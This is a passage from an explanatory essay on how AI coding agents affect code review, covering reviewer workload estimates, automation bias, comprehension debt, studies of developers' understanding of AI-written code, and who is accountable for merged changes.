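Polished code makes it harder for reviewers to decide where to spend their limited attention. They used to read more quickly when a change came from someone whose code usually worked. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's, because they can't tell how much of it the author has checked. Passing tests and a clear description are also weaker signs of quality when an agent supplies them for every change. In one case, an agent's fix solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how almost everyone viewed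 their mail, which the team noticed only after the merge.

The survey found that pull request descriptions now contain more of the needed context, yet 42 percent of respondents said poorly explained pull requests took them more extra time than before, and only 25 percent said less. An agent can describe its changes thoroughly even when the author can't explain the reasons for them.

Reviewers then have to work out the purpose themselves. Some authors also pass each review comment to their agent and send back whatever it produces. One interviewee ended up coaching someone else's agent through a pull request, which took more and more of their time and ended without a proper fix.

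Agarwal and colleagues include such effects in a broader theory of how agents change review. The theory has 26 factors, such as review load, thoroughness and the reviewer's skill, connected by 67 relationships, some of which form loops. For example, a reviewer might skim because the queue is long. More faults then reach the shared code, developers open more pull requests to fix them, and the queue grows. The theory's main claim is that whether review gets better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes the work, not on the agents themselves.

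Like the complaints about lost intent, the theory comes from practitioners' opinions. A language model sorted statements from their posts, and Agarwal and colleagues used those statements to build the theory's relationships by hand. Some of the posts may be AI-written, and people who sell review tools wrote others. The researchers offer the relationships as hypotheses for others to test. The survey supports several of these hypotheses, but it also relies on what developers say about themselves.

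Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, could make all of this worse. According to older automation research cited by He and colleagues, people can come to rely on a system too much when they can't keep up with supervising it. In code review, a tired person might trust the agent that wrote the code, or assume the code is fine because an AI reviewer flagged nothing. In Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey, 46 percent worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. This doesn't measure the bias, because the reviewers most affected by it may not worry at all.

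### Whether AI reviewers lighten the load

In the same survey, 78 percent of people said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68 percent said it had made them faster. But those who used it had slightly more difficulty keeping up.

AI review may still help despite this result, since people with the longest queues have the most reason to adopt it and might be worse off without it. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that code review could fill an eight-hour day. But the result suggests that faster reviews alone won't clear the queue when authors keep adding to it.

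AI reviewers also give people more to read. Eighty-nine percent of those who responded to AI comments on pull requests said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. Fifty-three percent found AI comments too long or complex at least half the time, and twenty-eight percent found them difficult or slow to verify at least that often.

Meta's randomized trials provide stronger evidence that AI output can slow reviewers down. Reviews tended to take longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches, likely because they felt obliged to check the patches as well as the original code. Hiding the patches from reviewers removed the slowdown.

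Who receives the AI's suggestions may therefore matter more than how good they are. An author can use them to fix the code before a colleague opens it, leaving the colleague less to read. When developers in the survey chose the two most helpful changes to their team's review process, apart from the use of AI reviewers, the most popular was an expectation that authors review their own work before submitting it.

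### One engineer's share of the reading

Danjou's figures make it possible to estimate the human time involved. They put the increase in output at 1.3 to 2.7 pull requests per engineer per day. Suppose each one needs a single reviewer, the engineers share the work equally, and a review takes 30 minutes. The first two rows of this table show the result, and the others change one assumption at a time:

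| Pull requests per engineer per day | Human time for each | Time per day | Time per five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 30 minutes | 39 minutes | 3¼ hours |
| 2.7 | 30 minutes | 81 minutes | 6¾ hours |
| 2.7, but larger | 52 minutes | 140 minutes | 11.7 hours |
| 2.7, with the author also reading the code | 60 minutes | 162 minutes | 13½ hours |

The first row happens to match the 3.2 hours a week that Google's developers spent on review before coding agents. The second falls within the 6 to 10 hours that the median respondent in Murphy-Hill and colleagues' survey reported. The third assumes that review time grows in proportion to pull request size, using He and colleagues' finding that the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

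A team could manage any of these loads if it wanted to. Even 13½ hours is about a third of a 40-hour week, and agents have taken over much of the typing that used to fill the rest. It is difficult partly because managers expect the team to use the saved hours to build more features. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked about organizational changes, 31 percent of respondents said their team had assigned more people or hours to review, and 27 percent said management had encouraged it.

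The reading becomes unmanageable if output keeps growing. One interviewee said they could produce five pull requests a day. If everyone on the team did that, and both the author and a colleague spent 30 minutes on each, every engineer would spend five hours a day reading code. At ten pull requests a day, it would take ten hours. Teams also start from very different levels of output. Jellyfish's analysis with OpenAI found that engineers went from 1.36 to 2.90 pull requests a week. One 30-minute review of each would take less than an hour and a half a week.

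### What annotation tools save

An annotation tool mostly saves time on writing comments and getting them to the agent, not on reading. If a reviewer spends 20 of the 30 minutes reading and thinking, and 10 writing comments, passing them on and checking the result, a tool that halves the second part saves 5 minutes per change. At 2.7 changes a day, daily review time falls from 81 minutes to about 68. This is a useful saving, but much smaller than the increase that agents caused. The tool saves almost nothing on a change that needs no comments.

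Annotating the plan could save more time because it can prevent a second review of the code. If reading a plan takes 5 minutes and a second full review takes 30, reading plans saves time overall when it prevents a second review for more than one change in six. That seems achievable for large changes that depend on knowledge the agent lacks. For a change that only renames a variable, the 5 minutes would almost always be wasted.

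An annotated plan can also save time for colleagues. In the survey, more information about the author's intent was the second most popular change, at 26 percent, just behind self-review at 27 percent. One engineering manager asks the team to write a plan that explains the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan with the code. The comments on the shop's coupon plan, for example, explain that support staff need to look up old coupons, so a colleague who read them would not have to ask why the code keeps those coupons.

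Total human hours may still go up, since the author now reads a plan and a diff they might otherwise have skipped. But an hour of the author's time probably achieves more than an hour of a colleague's, because the author already knows what the change is for and a colleague has to work it out. The answers about helpful changes are opinions, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure whether self-review or written intent made reviews faster.

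Annotation tools may also make review more bearable by keeping the code, the comments and the agent's corrections in one place. This could matter a good deal, since over half of reviewers feel more drained than before and a less tired reader may notice more. But these tools don't change how many lines a person can understand in an hour, and no published trial seems to have tested whether they help reviewers stay attentive for longer.

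A team that wants people to read all its code will therefore need to limit how much its agents produce. Some teams already do this indirectly by blocking pull requests above a certain size or complexity, which 18 percent of the survey's respondents had seen their team do. Other teams will use risk-based review and accept that people never see some of the code. If 180 percent more commits bring only 30 percent more releases, a team that limits output could probably give up many of the extra changes before customers noticed.

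## Understanding and responsibility when nobody reads the code

A team that merges agents' changes without reading them may not see more faults than before. At the company He and colleagues studied, unreviewed pull requests grew ninefold while the share of changes that developers undid fell slightly. But that share doesn't show whether anyone could repair the code without an agent, or who would be responsible for a failure.

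### The debt in unread code

Comprehension debt is the extra work a team faces later because it merged code that nobody on the team understands. Suppose an agent wrote the code that handles the shop's coupons, nobody read it, and six months later a customer manages to use one coupon twice. A developer who knows the code might go straight to the fault. Anyone else must first spend time working out how the shop stores coupons and which parts of the system change them. Comprehension debt differs from technical debt, which comes from badly built code, because it can arise even when the code is tidy and well tested.

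*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources, found that cognitive debt, another common name for the problem, can grow unnoticed while the code works and tests pass. Practitioners reported harder debugging, fragmented knowledge within teams and lower productivity. Developers have always forgotten their own code and inherited code from colleagues who left, but with AI they can also submit code they don't understand.

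The developers whose posts Agarwal and colleagues analyzed describe a loop. A reviewer who skims a change only vaguely understands how it works. Later changes build on that code, so the reviewer understands less of them and reviews them less well. General reviewing skill may decline in a similar way, because people learn to review partly by writing code and getting careful comments on it. These are hypotheses, and no study seems to have followed a team through the whole loop.

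### What people remember of AI-written code

Experiments have tested the first step, whether AI help leaves people understanding less. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Developers who had the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17 percent difference, and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and fixed them alone. This is a problem for the expectation that developers can supervise agents without writing code, because supervisors must debug when the agent fails.

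The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people "slower and dumber". Goedecke's *How does AI impact skill formation?* questions that conclusion, which some readers drew. The trial measured what people had learned about a new library in about an hour, and a developer directing an agent in a familiar system may not be trying to learn anything.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent with 54 computer science students, who each built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their files, while the other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored lower on 12 questions about their own code. The gap exceeded 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call large. It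 appeared in every type of question except predicting what would happen if part of the code changed, which is arguably the most useful of the four types of knowledge tested. Everyone then added features without the agent, and the agent group scored only slightly higher despite starting from better code.

Reading the agent's edits may have helped. The seven students who accepted edits file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for the six who let edits through automatically. But the file-by-file group also knew more about web development beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The result gives some support for reading diffs, though it also suggests that students learn less from reading code than from writing it.

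Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, compared the same 35 people under three conditions. Each person wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat tool. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted faults in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them:

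| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked lines that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The people in the last column were new to the code, like a colleague opening an unfamiliar pull request. Even authors who had used AI found more faults than they did, and found them faster, which is a good argument for having authors review their own code. But these authors had prompted a chat tool and fitted its answers into their code. Someone who only approves an agent's finished change may be closer to a person new to the code.

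The times support the other side. AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added half a minute to the search for faults, so the debt on such small pieces of code was much smaller than the time saved. With AI, though, participants also missed more faults. Several expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the task. They also searched for faults soon after the code was written, before they had time to forget it.

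Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about equally well with and without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement, except among users connected with elite competition teams. The study was observational, so it can't show that AI caused the difference.

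The three experiments described in detail used models that are now old, but newer models wouldn't necessarily leave people with a better understanding. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said their own mistakes had taught them where to look for faults. A better model would leave fewer mistakes to learn from and fewer occasions when a person had to step in.

### Whether annotating the plan is enough

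None of these experiments tested plan annotation. Balepur and colleagues list plan mode among the features that might reduce the loss of understanding, but leave the question to future work. In their closest evidence, the nine students who translated requirements into specific code terms in their prompts averaged 74 percent on the questions, while the 25 who copied requirements from the assignment averaged 65 percent. The two groups had similar background knowledge. Thinking about the implementation before the agent starts may therefore help, though students chose their own methods and some used more than one.

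A year later, the developer who annotated the shop's coupon plan might still know that coupons last 90 days and that support staff look up old ones. A colleague who had read only the diff would have seen the number 90 but might not have learned why the shop keeps expired coupons. However, the coupon log isn't in the annotated plan, so if marketing's coupon count fell to zero, remembering the plan wouldn't help the developer find the missing line.

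Annotation seems to teach developers more about what the software is for than how it works. That is enough to decide what the shop should build next or to recognize that a behavior is wrong, but probably not to repair the checkout in a hurry without an agent. Agarwal and colleagues' theory similarly predicts that concentrating on intent and architecture adds to comprehension debt, even when reviewers pay close attention. A developer who wants some of both kinds of understanding could annotate the plan and then read the parts of the diff that other code depends on.

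### Explanations on demand

People who favor leaving the reading to machines can reply that nobody needs to remember how code works if an agent can explain it in a minute. This argument is serious because teams never return to some of their code. Suppose reading a change takes 30 minutes, and one unread change in ten later takes an extra two hours of work because nobody understands it. Reading all ten takes five hours and saves two. If an agent's explanation cuts the extra work to 20 minutes, reading is even less worthwhile as a way to save time later. It becomes worthwhile when developers return to the code often, or when a delay would be very expensive, for example because customers can't pay in the meantime.

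Some people do learn well from explanations they request. Among Shen and Tamkin's participants, the four who only had the assistant write the code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 percent and took only about four and a half minutes longer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which 211 people took a test without AI after some had used an assistant. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains were concentrated among people who had used it to explain concepts.

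In Balepur and colleagues' study, by contrast, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5 percent, the lowest of any prompting style. (According to the paper's text, the students who copied the requirements scored lowest, but its table puts them slightly higher.) In all these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI, so curious people may have asked better questions and confused people may have needed more explanations.

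A convincing test would have some teams read an agent's changes as they merged, while others read none but could question a current agent at any time. Months later, both groups would face the same failures in that code, and researchers would compare how long correct repairs took and how many repairs caused new faults. The agent should sometimes give a plausible but wrong explanation, because people who have read the code may be better at noticing. If the teams that had read nothing did just as well, the need to understand the code would no longer be a good reason to read it routinely.

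### Being answerable to a colleague

When another person reviews code, both the writer and the reviewer have a reason to care whether it works. For *Accountability in Code Review*, Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) first interviewed 16 software engineers about why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The engineers mentioned personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. The researchers then held four focus groups of five or six people, who spent an hour on simulated peer review and another hour on reviews by a language model.

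In the peer reviews, the reviewer came to share accountability with the author. One participant said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author". When the language model did the review, only the author was accountable. The same participant would take the model's suggestions less seriously than a coworker's because "you cannot hold the model accountable". Another said that no reputation or personal pride was at stake in front of a machine.

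The participants generally thought the model's reviews were good, although some complained that it didn't have access to the rest of the code. That complaint dates from early 2024, and many AI reviewers can now search the whole project. But even a better model has no reputation to lose, which favors human review, at least in a team. This is a weaker argument for annotation, because a developer who marks up their own agent's plan has no colleague sharing the responsibility unless they show the plan to one.

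*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami and colleagues, 2025) found that engineers still felt accountable when working with an AI reviewer, but to their own standards rather than to their peers. A conscientious developer might therefore behave much the same, but one who mainly worries about what colleagues think might not. The study doesn't establish that people write worse code when a machine reviews it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who expected review to remain essential. Almost all expected language models to take part in it, but the researchers see a long-term risk to accountability and trust.

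### What reviewers ask for before they start

Reviewers also want to know that someone takes responsibility for a change before they spend time on it. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 66.5 percent of reviewers wanted the automated checks to pass before they reviewed an AI pull request in detail, and 56.9 percent wanted a clear description. Evidence that a known person would maintain the code mattered to 41.8 percent. Only 19.2 percent said they applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change. The most common reason to postpone or skip a review, chosen by 64.9 percent, was a vague or generic AI-written description.

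Passing the checks also counted for less when an AI had written the code. These are the shares of respondents who would probably accept a change that passed, without asking for more explanation:

| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Updating documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganizing code without changing its behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Improving performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
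| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

The largest drop makes sense, because tests can't fully confirm that reorganizing code left its behavior unchanged. But the question about AI code specifically mentioned explanation by a person, so the differences may overstate the effect of authorship.

Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the work left to the reviewer when an author hasn't explained, tested or taken ownership of a change. A colleague has to do this work immediately, whereas comprehension debt falls on whoever works on the code later. One respondent complained of authors who treat the reviewer "as a human debugger to clean up after their bot".

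In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 55.6 percent of respondents would ask a newcomer to demonstrate understanding before reviewing a submission they suspected was low-effort AI code. Passing tests wouldn't be enough, because a developer can pass them without understanding the code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar program, and one passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution. Among Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 82.4 percent considered how newcomers respond to feedback highly influential, compared with 23.4 percent for an active GitHub profile. An agent can draft those responses too, so this sign is also becoming less reliable.

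These demands support author-side review more than they support line-by-line reading by a second person, and an annotated plan could meet some of them.

### Who has to sign

GitHub considers the developer who clicks "Merge" accountable for the code, even if a model wrote part of it. It also says that developers are responsible for any code they commit, which includes understanding what it does. The developer who commits an agent's work and the one who merges it may be different people. Because a team can now count Copilot's approval as one of those required, the person who merges a change may be the only person who could have read it.

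Open-source projects have begun to write rules on AI use. Hora and Robbes, as summarized by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51 percent required contributors to disclose AI use and 74 percent required human involvement. Some policies make the contributor responsible for understanding, checking and maintaining the work. Others restrict or reject AI-generated code because of doubts about its origin, its quality or who is accountable for it.

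Disclosure is hard to enforce, since a contributor can say nothing. A rule that contributors must understand their changes is easier to apply because a maintainer can ask about the code, though asking takes some of the time the rule is meant to save. Survey respondents suggested other rules, such as limiting how many AI pull requests one person can have open, or sending login code changes to the engineer in charge of that code.

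Rewind still has a person merge every agent-written change, while Vercel and Meta exempt some low-risk ones. Agarwal and colleagues' theory predicts that requiring sign-off on every change will slow a team down, but requiring it only for important changes can speed the team up. It also predicts that people will review more carefully if the team doesn't accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, though nobody has tested either prediction.

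### Answering for code without reading it

Suppose the shop requires a named person to approve every change, and a developer approves the code that handles coupons without reading it. When marketing finds that the coupon log is empty, the manager knows whom to ask, but the records are still missing. The approval identifies who is to blame but gives no assurance that the code is right. It may even do harm if colleagues take it as evidence that somebody checked the code.

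The threat of blame can make people read more carefully, but only if the review queue leaves them time. This weakens the argument for compulsory sign-off, but not for careful reading.

A team can also take responsibility for code nobody has read. Every hour, the shop could compare the number of orders using coupons with the number of entries in the coupon log, and alert a developer if they differ. That alert would reveal the deleted logging call soon after release. A developer who sets up such checks, responds to the alerts and can quickly withdraw a faulty change is doing much of what owning code requires. This strengthens the case for leaving routine reading to machines.

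The alarm would exist only if somebody knew that marketing used the log. In the earlier example, the developer knew this but didn't mention it until they saw the deleted line in the diff. Monitoring also detects damage only after it has started. The shop can refund a delivery charge, but it can't make customers' addresses private again after a leak. The person responsible for a change that could do lasting harm therefore has a strong reason to read the code, or have someone competent read it, before release.

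Teams could record what the approver did before signing off, such as reading the whole diff, checking the plan, trying the program or relying on the tests. A developer who later had to fix the coupon code would then know whether to look for a colleague who understood it or start by asking an agent.
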